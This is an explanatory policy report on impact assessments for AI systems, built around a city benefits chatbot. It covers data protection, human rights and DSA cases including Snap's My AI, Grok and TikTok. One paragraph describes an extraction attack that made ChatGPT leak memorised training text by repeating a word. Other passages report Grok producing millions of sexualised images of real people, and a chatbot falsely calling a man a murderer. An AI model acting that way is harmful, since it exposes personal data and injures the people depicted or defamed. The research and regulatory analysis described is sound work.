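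Selbst still sees a second purpose for assessments, which is to leave a record of what a company knew, tested and decided, because regulators can learn from even a reluctant company's record. That seems right, provided somebody outside the company reads it. It also suggests that the city should ask the software firm for a dated list of the designs it rejected, with the test results that led it to reject them. This would be more useful than a statement that the firm "considered fairness", because the list would be hard to invent and could help the next buyer.

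Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, describe an impact as a measure that people with the power to set the terms have agreed to use in place of a harm. The measure may be a poor substitute. The city might count the share of answers that match the benefit rules, while a resident may care more about being repeatedly redirected for a week or having to tell a machine about a disability. A thorough assessment can still miss these experiences if they are not on its list of impacts, and better record-keeping would not fix that.

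Assessors cannot measure everything, so they have to select, and specialists know about dangers that residents may not have heard of, such as attackers extracting data from a model. A practical response is to let affected people dispute the list of impacts before anyone starts measuring. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) quotes Metcalf's group, who call affected communities "often the foremost experts in the potential harms they regularly encounter". Most assessments the paper discusses rely instead on academic literature, company reports or expert judgement. The paper also points out that European law largely leaves it to technology providers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which lets a company concentrate on those that are cheapest to fix.

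Inviting comments does not guarantee influence, even in the field that invented the practice. When the Council on Environmental Quality removed its government-wide NEPA regulations, it received about 108,385 submissions. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) classes about 90,123 as campaign form letters and about 457 as unique comments. None of the submissions changed the outcome. The council's main reason was that it lacked legal authority to keep the rules, which comments about their value could not change. But the rules had also stopped applying two weeks after the comment period closed, months before the council published its replies. The city would do better to consult 30 claimants before it writes the specification than 3,000 after it has signed the contract, and to publish what it changed as a result.

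### Adapting the procedure to open-ended systems

NEPA already has a device for projects too varied for one study. In "tiering", an agency first assesses a whole programme and then writes shorter assessments of individual projects, which refer back to the first. The city could assess the chatbot as a whole once, covering its supplier, privacy and languages, and then assess each class of use separately. (The personal data would also need a data protection impact assessment.) A first attempt might look like this:

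| Class of use | Who could lose, and how | Alternative to compare | Reason not to launch this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining published rules | Residents who miss a deadline or condition | Clearer web pages and better search | No more accurate than search for people in a hurry |
| Estimating eligibility | Entitled residents who give up | A fixed calculator, or a caseworker by phone | Too many false "no" answers in a test on past cases |
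| Drafting forms and appeals | Residents who sign something untrue or leave out their best argument | An advice charity | Residents cannot spot errors in the draft |
| Anything else people type | People in crisis who get a benefits answer | Handover to a human | No staff available to take the handover |

Some of the companies in Berrick's study already use one assessment for several comparable uses, but it is unclear what makes uses comparable. A workable test is whether the same people would bear the loss from an error and the same safeguard would catch it. By that test, explaining a rule and estimating eligibility need separate assessments, even though they share the same model, filters and screen.

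The last two columns are meant to make refusal a real option. An environmental statement traditionally compares a project with doing nothing, although US guidance of February 2025 told agencies to consider that option only if it is "feasible". Doing without a chatbot is nearly always feasible, since the city has been paying benefits without one. The condition for refusing should be written down before the test results arrive, when nobody yet has a launch date to defend. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) includes a related criterion for AI in the public interest, that a project should explain publicly why it uses AI and why that works better than the alternatives. The city may well find that a fixed calculator estimates eligibility more reliably than any language model, and that the chatbot should only explain the result.

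To fill in the second column, the city needs to know about harms that its own staff have not thought of. Kieslich and colleagues propose finding them through scenario-writing. Organisers tell participants what the technology can and cannot do and how to write a good story. Each participant then writes a story alone about the technology's future effects, and explains which values lie behind it and what might prevent the harm. Researchers sort the stories by type of impact, count how often each type appears, and keep quotations to preserve detail. A claimant's story might include a phrase that a tester with a list of benefit rules might never try. For example, a mother tells the chatbot that her partner "sometimes stays over", learns that they count as a couple, and stops claiming.

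Some studies have tried the method. Kieslich's group collected scenarios about generative AI in the news from 119 consumers, developers and content creators, and scenarios about personal chatbots from 106 people in the United States. In a third study, Julia Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4 write scenarios with and without a transparency law in place, and 234 people rated them. These studies show that ordinary people can give varied and specific accounts of harm, and that researchers can compare the concerns of different groups. They did not test whether the harms later occurred, or whether any organisation changed a product because of the scenarios. Having a model write the scenarios is cheaper, but it loses the personal experience that was the reason for asking claimants.

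Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method costs money, produces no standard measure, and may miss people who are unable or unwilling to take part. The instructions also shape the stories, so participants who have just read that chatbots invent facts will probably write about invented facts. The city should use the stories to decide what to test, and not treat how often a harm appears as its probability. If nine of 30 claimants write about couples and shared homes, caseworkers should ask the chatbot 50 questions on those subjects and count the wrong answers.

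The assessment has to continue after launch. Berrick found that companies increasingly assess a system several times, at different points in its life. The same companies often struggled to get information from model developers, anticipate risks and decide whether they had reduced a risk enough. These accounts are anonymous and come mostly from members of a privacy organisation, so companies less interested in privacy may well do less. Berrick suggests asking suppliers fewer questions, finding the people there who can answer them and, where appropriate, looking for another supplier.

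At each reassessment, the city should compare its predictions with what happened. The American agencies no longer have to do this when they rely on past reviews for a new exclusion. If the city expected at most two wrong refusals in every hundred eligibility estimates, caseworkers can check a sample after three months. Outsiders can do part of this work. Züger and colleagues developed their method with non-governmental organisations for external audits after deployment. Auditors interview the people behind a project about its governance, its data and its social, environmental and economic effects, then rate the answers in a form that the public can debate. The method does not certify projects or check legal compliance. Because it relies on interviews with the project's own people, the city would still have to find the residents who stopped using the chatbot and ask them why.

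## Data protection impact assessment

Residents will tell the benefits chatbot about their health, income and households, so the city also has to assess what happens to their personal data. This has been a legal duty in the EU since 2018 under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept almost the same text after leaving the EU, under the heading *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the city. The software firm is a "processor", which handles data on the city's behalf.

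### Article 35, step by step

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Some uses always require one, such as large-scale use of health data, or automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. For other uses, European regulators' guidance lists nine criteria and advises an assessment in most cases that meet two. The chatbot meets at least three, because it uses new technology, its users are often vulnerable, and disability claims involve health data. The city should finish the assessment before any pilot with real residents.

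A data protection impact assessment begins with a description of what will happen to the data, which is easiest to write by following one message. Suppose a resident types that her partner sometimes stays over and that she has stopped taking her medication. The description should show which companies receive that message, whether the model developer trains on it, who can read the logs, and when each copy is deleted.

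The city then asks whether it needs the data and whether the intrusion is proportionate to the benefit. Residents can learn the rules of child benefit without giving a name. Estimating eligibility requires income and household details, but a fixed calculator might do this without storing a conversation. One assessment may cover several similar operations with similar risks, so the city can reuse the classes of use from its wider impact assessment.

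Next, the city rates each risk to residents by likelihood and severity. A leak of chat logs may be unlikely, but it could reveal a resident's new address to a violent partner. The rating covers more than privacy. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) explains that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets "rights and freedoms" as human rights in general. The assessment should therefore also include the risk that a resident loses income because the chatbot misreads her household details.

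For each risk, the city chooses safeguards and records how much they reduce it. It could remove names and claim numbers before a message reaches the model, and bar the developer by contract from training on conversations. It must take advice from its data protection officer and, "where appropriate", seek residents' views.

If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the city to consult the national regulator before going ahead. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the project. But the city rates the remaining risk itself, and if it chooses "medium" instead of "high", it does not have to consult the regulator.

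### Bridges: a careful assessment with a wrong premise

In 2017 South Wales Police began using cameras at public events to compare passers-by with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, nearly all of them belonging to people the police did not suspect of anything. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court. He lost at first, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

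In its impact assessment, the force explained how the system worked, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive, and discussed the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges therefore rejected some of the criticisms of the assessment. But the force had also concluded that the system complied with Article 8, and the court found that it did not, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Having missed this problem, the force had not properly assessed the resulting risks or set out measures to deal with them. Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the policing counterpart of Article 35, requires both.

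The city could make the same mistake by writing ten good pages about encryption while wrongly assuming it has legal authority to collect what residents type.

The court did not decide whether the assessment should have covered racial and gender bias. The Information Commissioner had criticised it for ignoring both, but that point fell outside the ground of appeal. The court instead considered bias under a different law, the duty on public bodies to consider equality. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men. Many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlists. The officer could not know the race or sex of people who were scanned but did not trigger an alert, because the system deleted their data at once to protect their privacy. The supplier would not disclose its training data,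 which it called commercially sensitive. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the force still had to satisfy itself that the software was not unacceptably biased.

An organisation may need to run a separate test, with volunteers or invented cases, to check for bias without keeping everyone's data. If a city lets its supplier withhold information as "commercially sensitive", the city remains responsible for what it failed to find out.

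### Snap's My AI: five assessments of one chatbot

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying UK users on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. It ran on OpenAI's technology. During the early-access period, about 35.5% of its average daily users were aged 13 to 17.

Snap had dated its first assessment three days before the launch and produced three more by 26 May. When the ICO asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, describing it as a "live document", so the ICO demanded every version under its legal powers. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken Articles 35 and 36, and proposed to bar it from using UK users' data for My AI until it had a proper assessment. Snap submitted a fifth version on 22 November.

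The ICO's decision compares the versions in enough detail to guide other organisations. Most of its criticisms of the first four versions were provisional findings.

| Required part | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Did not adequately explain how Snap used chats for advertising or how long it kept each type of data | Followed the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, with retention periods |
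| Necessity and proportionality | Did not consider how a chatbot differs from ordinary search | Considered whether people would tell a chatbot more sensitive things |
| Risks | One-word ratings without reasons | Seven risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for teenagers |
| Safeguards | No extra measures for teenagers in the first two versions; unexplained references to internal policies | Measures for teenagers, the expected effect of each safeguard, and reasons for rejecting alternatives |

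All four early versions also recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which should have led Snap to consult the regulator before launch. Snap replied that this was a clerical error and that it had judged the risk to be medium. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO noted some inconsistency between Snap's claim of a "careful, thorough and rigorous" process and its failure to notice the error in four successive versions, but accepted the explanation. Either Snap launched without a required consultation or nobody was reading the document properly, and in both cases the assessment was a weak safeguard.

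In May 2024 the ICO concluded that Snap had complied with Article 35 as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, and had not breached Article 36. It issued no final order. The ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

The approval was narrow, because the ICO did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or whether it kept data for too long. The ICO also declined to endorse Snap's prediction that people would, if anything, be more guarded with My AI than with a search engine. Snap first rated as high the risk that teenagers would not understand how it used their data, then lowered the rating to low after safeguards that included clearer information. The decision mentions no test of whether teenagers understood this information. The city should run such a test with a few dozen residents before it relies on a notice to lower any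 risk rating.

### What generative models change

An assessment under Article 35 depends on the organisation being able to describe the personal data it uses. A developer that has copied billions of web pages can describe that data only in broad terms, and most people named on those pages do not know that it has their data. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) treats such scraping as high-risk, "invisible" processing. The ICO considers "legitimate interests" the only legal basis realistically available for it under current practice. To rely on this basis, the developer must show that it needs the data and that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The city cannot do that assessment for the developer, but it can ask to see it.

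A language model can memorise whole passages of scraped text while learning to predict the next word fragment, especially passages that occur many times, and can later reproduce them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, inspected 1,800 promising samples and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text. A few dozen included people's names or contact details. Two years later, a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The chatbot eventually began reproducing training text, and the team recovered over 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. Those rates do not apply to today's models, but the second experiment shows that a chatbot can reproduce training text in response to an unusual request even if it does not appear to in ordinary use.

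A model that memorises its training data may itself contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, whether through a direct attack or ordinary questions. The city should therefore ask for the results of extraction tests, and not rely on a supplier's assurance that its model "stores no personal data". The EDPB also expects deployers to make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

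Chatbots also make things up about real people. ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed in correct details about his family and home town. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in 2025. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a general warning that chatbots make mistakes does little to help someone whose neighbours read such a story. Benefits advice rarely depends on facts about named third parties, so the city's chatbot can refuse to discuss such people.

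Users also volunteer sensitive facts. Snap acknowledged in its fifth assessment that people might type in details of their health, sexuality, religion or politics, and that they might mention other people who had never chosen to use My AI. Both are more likely with a benefits chatbot, because claimants asking about disability rules are likely to describe their illnesses, and the housing rules require them to say who lives with them. A notice telling residents not to share sensitive information would be unrealistic, so the city should design the logs on the assumption that they will contain it.

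Finally, people often have a right to have their data erased. The city can delete a chat log or remove a page from the chatbot's search index. Removing a fact that a model has learned is much harder, because the fact is spread across the model's parameters. The developer can retrain the model without it, which is expensive, or filter it out of answers, which only hides it. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed the fact. This difficulty is another reason for the city to forbid training on residents' conversations.

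### Guidance and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 the EDPB adopted a common form for these assessments to make them more uniform, according to its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) calls for details of who took part, what prompted the assessment and what changed between versions. Public consultation ran until June. According to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a law firm's summary, national regulators are expected either to adopt the form outright or to align their own with it. A version history is useful, but Snap's error survived because nobody reread the parts that had not changed.

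The ICO published its expectations of generative AI developers on 8 October 2026. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds that they broadly match the EDPB's position but differ on documentation and sensitive data, so a company that operates in both the UK and the EU cannot assume that one document will satisfy both regulators. The following month, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) addressed advertising in chatbots, which the early versions of Snap's assessment had barely explained.

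Regulators sometimes punish poor assessments. In November 2025, Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million because its assessments of facial recognition at airports did not meet Article 35. The ICO has recently relied on persuasion with developers of generative AI. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers changed their data practices under its scrutiny. Poireault (2026) describes these changes in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* as commitments to improve, so some may not be finished.

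Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which its staff discuss products with companies before launch. They dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. That is far more than any court is likely to examine, but the figure doesn't show how many products became safer as a result.

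### How much to build on this regime

The data protection impact assessment is arguably the strongest existing regime on which to build checks of generative AI. The duty to carry one out applies before harm occurs, and it covers a small city as well as a frontier developer, whatever the size of the model. Regulators can demand the document and stop the project. They can also fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 35, although EU countries may exempt public bodies such as cities from fines. US environmental law, by comparison, leaves enforcement largely to opponents who can afford to sue.

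But the GDPR does not require anyone to publish an assessment. The public knows what was wrong with Snap's only because the ICO investigated, and the ICO published its decision with the number of users and several safeguards blacked out. Residents cannot challenge a rating in an unpublished assessment, and other cities cannot learn from it. The city should publish its assessment, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker.

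The regime also depends on a regulator with time to check assessments, and even a well-run one could read only a small share of those that organisations write. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* reports that the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in the same month, June 2026, as the ICO prepared to hand over to a board-run Information Commission.

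The most serious gap is that the law covers only the handling of personal data. If a resident gives no personal details and the chatbot tells her the wrong deadline for a disability claim, the error has nothing to do with how the city handled her data. When a model explains how to make a weapon, the danger likewise doesn't come from the handling of personal data. Broader harms to rights, such as those from the sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, also need a wider assessment than a data protection impact assessment.

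The European Commission has proposed a change to the definition of personal data that may further shrink the law's coverage. The proposal is in a package separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance* reports that the EDPB has warned the change could significantly weaken protection. The package with the new definition would also make assessments more consistent by creating EU-wide lists of when one is due and a common method for carrying it out.

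The city can make the Article 35 assessment the core of a larger file that also covers risks involving no personal data, starting with wrong answers about deadlines. The legal duty to do the assessment provides a deadline, a responsible organisation and access to the supplier's information. The city can rate the added risks, and set safeguards and review dates for them, in the same way as for the data protection risks.

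## Assessing effects on rights and on society

If a disabled resident loses her benefit because she was given the wrong deadline, this harms her right to social security. Three procedures are designed to find such harms. Companies carry out the first voluntarily. EU law requires the other two, each from different organisations.

| Procedure | Who does it | When | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
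| Human rights impact assessment | Any company that follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Before new activities, then regularly | None required |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, if they deploy certain high-risk systems | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | A regulator receives the results |
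| Systemic risk assessment (Digital Services Act, Article 34) | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Yearly independent audit; the European Commission can investigate and fine |

### Rating severity on the benefits chatbot

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, a responsible company finds out how its work affects people's rights, acts on the findings, checks whether the action worked and reports publicly. It consults the people it may affect and considers the risks to them, whereas an ordinary corporate risk register may list a harm only if it could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity.

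The city can use the same method. It would list the rights at stake, such as social security, privacy, equal treatment and a way to challenge decisions, and work out how the chatbot could harm each one. It would then ask who is responsible. The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it through a business partner. A distant model developer may only be linked to a wrong refusal, but it should still use whatever influence it has to prevent others.

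The assessor rates severity by scale (how grave the harm is for each person), scope (how many people it affects) and reversibility (whether anyone can restore them to their earlier position).

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entitled resident gets a wrong "no" and never claims | High: she loses money for food and rent | 40 people a year | Partial: the city may backdate payments but cannot undo an eviction |
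| A chat log reveals a new address to a violent partner | Extreme | One household | None |
| Answers in Somali are vaguer than in the main local language | Moderate | 900 people a year | Good, if staff notice and call them |
| The chatbot gives the wrong office hours | Low | 5,000 people a year | Almost complete |

A harm can be severe on one of these dimensions alone, so the city should not average them. If it scored each dimension out of five, the leaked address would get 5, 1 and 5, and a wrong child benefit deadline sent to every parent might get 3, 5 and 3. Both average 3.7, although the leak could end in a death.

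The city also estimates how likely each harm is. But under the Guiding Principles, an organisation that cannot fix everything at once starts with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it waited. The leak therefore stays near the top of the list even if it is unlikely, whereas a risk matrix that multiplies severity by likelihood could put it at the bottom.

### Myanmar: a thorough assessment, too late

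The Guiding Principles do not force a company to do this work on time. In July 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook helped set off deadly riots in Mandalay, Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya.

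Facebook did not commission a human rights impact assessment of its role in Myanmar until 2018. The consultancy BSR interviewed about 60 people there and recommended that Facebook enforce its rules better and prepare for the 2020 election. When Facebook published the report that November, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. The assessment could improve what Facebook did next, but it would have been most useful before Facebook became the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, or at the latest after the Mandalay riots.

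### The duty in Article 27

The AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. If the city's chatbot estimates eligibility for benefits, it is on the high-risk list and the city must do this assessment. Building the system does not by itself give the software firm the same duty. Banks that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness do have it, as do insurers that use it to price life or health cover.

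The city must describe the process in which it will use the chatbot, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the chatbot may affect. It then sets out the specific risks to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how residents can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and puts a summary in an EU database. The city can build on its data protection impact assessment where that already covers a point.

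Article 27 does not yet apply, so no one can say how well it works, but its text has some weaknesses. The city has to notify the regulator but does not have to wait for a reply. Consulting residents is only a suggestion in the Act's preamble. The city also has to describe only use "in line with" the system's intended purpose, which leaves out much of what people will type into an open text box. It should add a row for unintended uses, as in its wider impact assessment.

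### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, places its heaviest duties on services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Each year, the companies that run these services must assess "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health. They must rate the severity and probability of each risk, consider how the design of their service affects it, such as through recommendations or advertising, and take measures to reduce it.

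An independent auditor, paid by the company, then checks compliance and may recommend changes. The company responds in an "audit implementation report". According to the European Commission, all of these documents go to the regulators, and the company publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. The public therefore sees far more than it does under data protection law, though this can be a year or more after the events.

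### Grok

X, Elon Musk's social network, had been building the chatbot Grok into its service since 2024. People could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after it.

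The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of all the images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65% as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total for that period as 4.6 million, so an estimated three million or so were sexualised.

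The group's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The group also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, and neither estimate shows how many of the people were real and had not consented. But if only a tenth of the images in the newspaper's lower estimate showed real people who had not consented, Grok would still have made 180,000 such images in nine days.

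X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and, on 14 January, stopped Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothes. Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website.

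On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether X sent it a separate risk assessment before launching features with a critical impact. The second question should be fairly easy to settle by checking whether X has a document dated before the launch, though X could still argue that the features did not reach the "critical" threshold. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* points out that sexual deepfakes were already a well-known risk of generative AI, which makes it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable.

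*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three published yearly reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which an assessor could have learned by asking. The case against X was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.

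### TikTok, Meta and Temu

X left the risky feature out of its reports. TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, named their risks, but the Commission objects to how they then handled those risks. Both cases are at the preliminary stage, so the companies can still reply.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission, 6 November 2026) concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows a user video after video about sadness, isolation or body image. Each video may be harmless by itself. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed did not work and that its "not interested" button stopped having an effect after a while.

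Rating a broad group of risks together can hide a real one, as TikTok's 2025 assessment shows. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok gave rabbit holes no rating of their own. It rated them as part of "Online Engagement Risks", a group that also included extended use and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the group's severity medium-high and its probability "likely", then lowered the remaining risk to medium, partly because of the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But rabbit holes consist largely of videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a teenager still sees five sad videos in a row.

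On 3 December 2026 the Commission addressed fraudulent advertising on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who appeared to have profited from an investment. Meta had identified the risk, yet the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly reports. If the Commission is right, Meta repeatedly had the early warning that an impact assessment is supposed to provide.

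The Commission has also reached a final decision on a poor risk assessment, fining the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers came across illegal goods. An outside laboratory bought goods from the site and tested them, which Temu could have done itself, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests.

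### What the auditors concluded

The auditors' published conclusions gave little warning of these problems.

| Service | Alleged or confirmed fault | Status in early December 2026 | Auditors on the duty to assess risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Grok's risks not properly assessed before launch | Under investigation | Negative in the first round, for other gaps; no conclusion in the second |
| TikTok | Poor analysis of rabbit holes | Preliminary finding | No conclusion in the first round |
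| Facebook and Instagram | Poor analysis of scam advertising | Preliminary finding | No conclusion in the first round |
| Temu | Assessment not based on its own service | Fined | No published audit by December 2025 |

Most of the gaps in the audits are deliberate. An industry group of accounting firms advised its members, in many cases, to avoid conclusions on any duty that the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) finds no legal basis for this practice. It leaves the audits without conclusions on the duties where there is most reason to want them.

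FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, ignored the advice. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X declined to act on these findings and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by BDO, reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the main duties to assess and reduce risk. The audit period ended on 30 June 2025, six months before the flood of images, so no auditor could have tested for it, but BDO could have asked why X's risk assessment left out a chatbot that was already running on the site.

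*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They confirmed that a company had a documented process and had matched each risk to some measure. At least three advised their clients to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment. None of the three said that a particular feature should have had one, the judgement that mattered for Grok.

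The overall audit opinions make the results look more severe than they are, because one negative conclusion on any of dozens of duties makes the whole opinion negative. According to Tech Policy Press, every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion in the first round, and KPMG (2026) counts 19 services with negative opinions in the second. Between the two rounds, the share of individual conclusions that were positive rose from 72% to 79%, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG, which was TikTok's auditor in the first round. Companies may have improved, but the figures would also improve if critical auditors lost their clients, as FTI did.

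### Is systemic risk too vague to audit?

Auditors reasonably complain that the DSA does not define how much harm to "civic discourse" is too much, whereas an accountant can compare a company's accounts with detailed standards. Albert describes the duties as having "no settled benchmarks". The auditors left their clients to decide what the duties require. EY agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and BDO's audit report lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks among X's responsibilities. An auditor who accepts this is checking the company against its own standard.

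Holznagel replies that interpreting the law is part of an auditor's job and that different auditors may reasonably disagree, as judges do. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing the different risks. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that the Commission's cases are making the duty concrete.

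That last argument is largely right for risks that investigators can observe. After the Temu decision, an auditor can check whether an assessment uses evidence from the company's own service, takes account of outside research, and examines how the service's design spreads harm. The TikTok case also shows that evidence for a safeguard must measure what the safeguard is meant to change. The Commission's investigators could test TikTok's feed without access to the exact algorithm, so an auditor with a legal right to the company's data has little excuse for not running similar tests.

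*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections and public debate in the second round of company reports. Enforcement is also slow. The Temu case took 19 months from opening to fine, and the Commission spent two and a half years developing the investigative tools behind the TikTok findings. Companies and auditors should not wait for a decision on every kind of risk. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly report on recurrent risks and measures against them, which auditors could use as a starting point.

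### Adapting these assessments to chatbots

ChatGPT is the first test of how the DSA regime applies to a chatbot in its own right. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and the additional duties apply by January 2027. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

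Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, however. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. The term also matters for Grok, which Vergnolle considers either part of X or a related system. The Commission should settle the question in the Grok case. Until it does, an assessor should list every place where people can reach the model, including separate apps and websites, and give a reason for leaving any of them out. Otherwise a company can improve its public account but leave the same feature running in a separate app or website.

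The assessment also has to cover people who never use the service. Grok's images of women were made from photographs that the women or other people had posted. A survey of Grok's users would have missed these women, so an assessor should consult groups that support victims of image abuse before a company releases an image editor. For the benefits chatbot, the assessment has to cover a partner or lodger whom a claimant describes.

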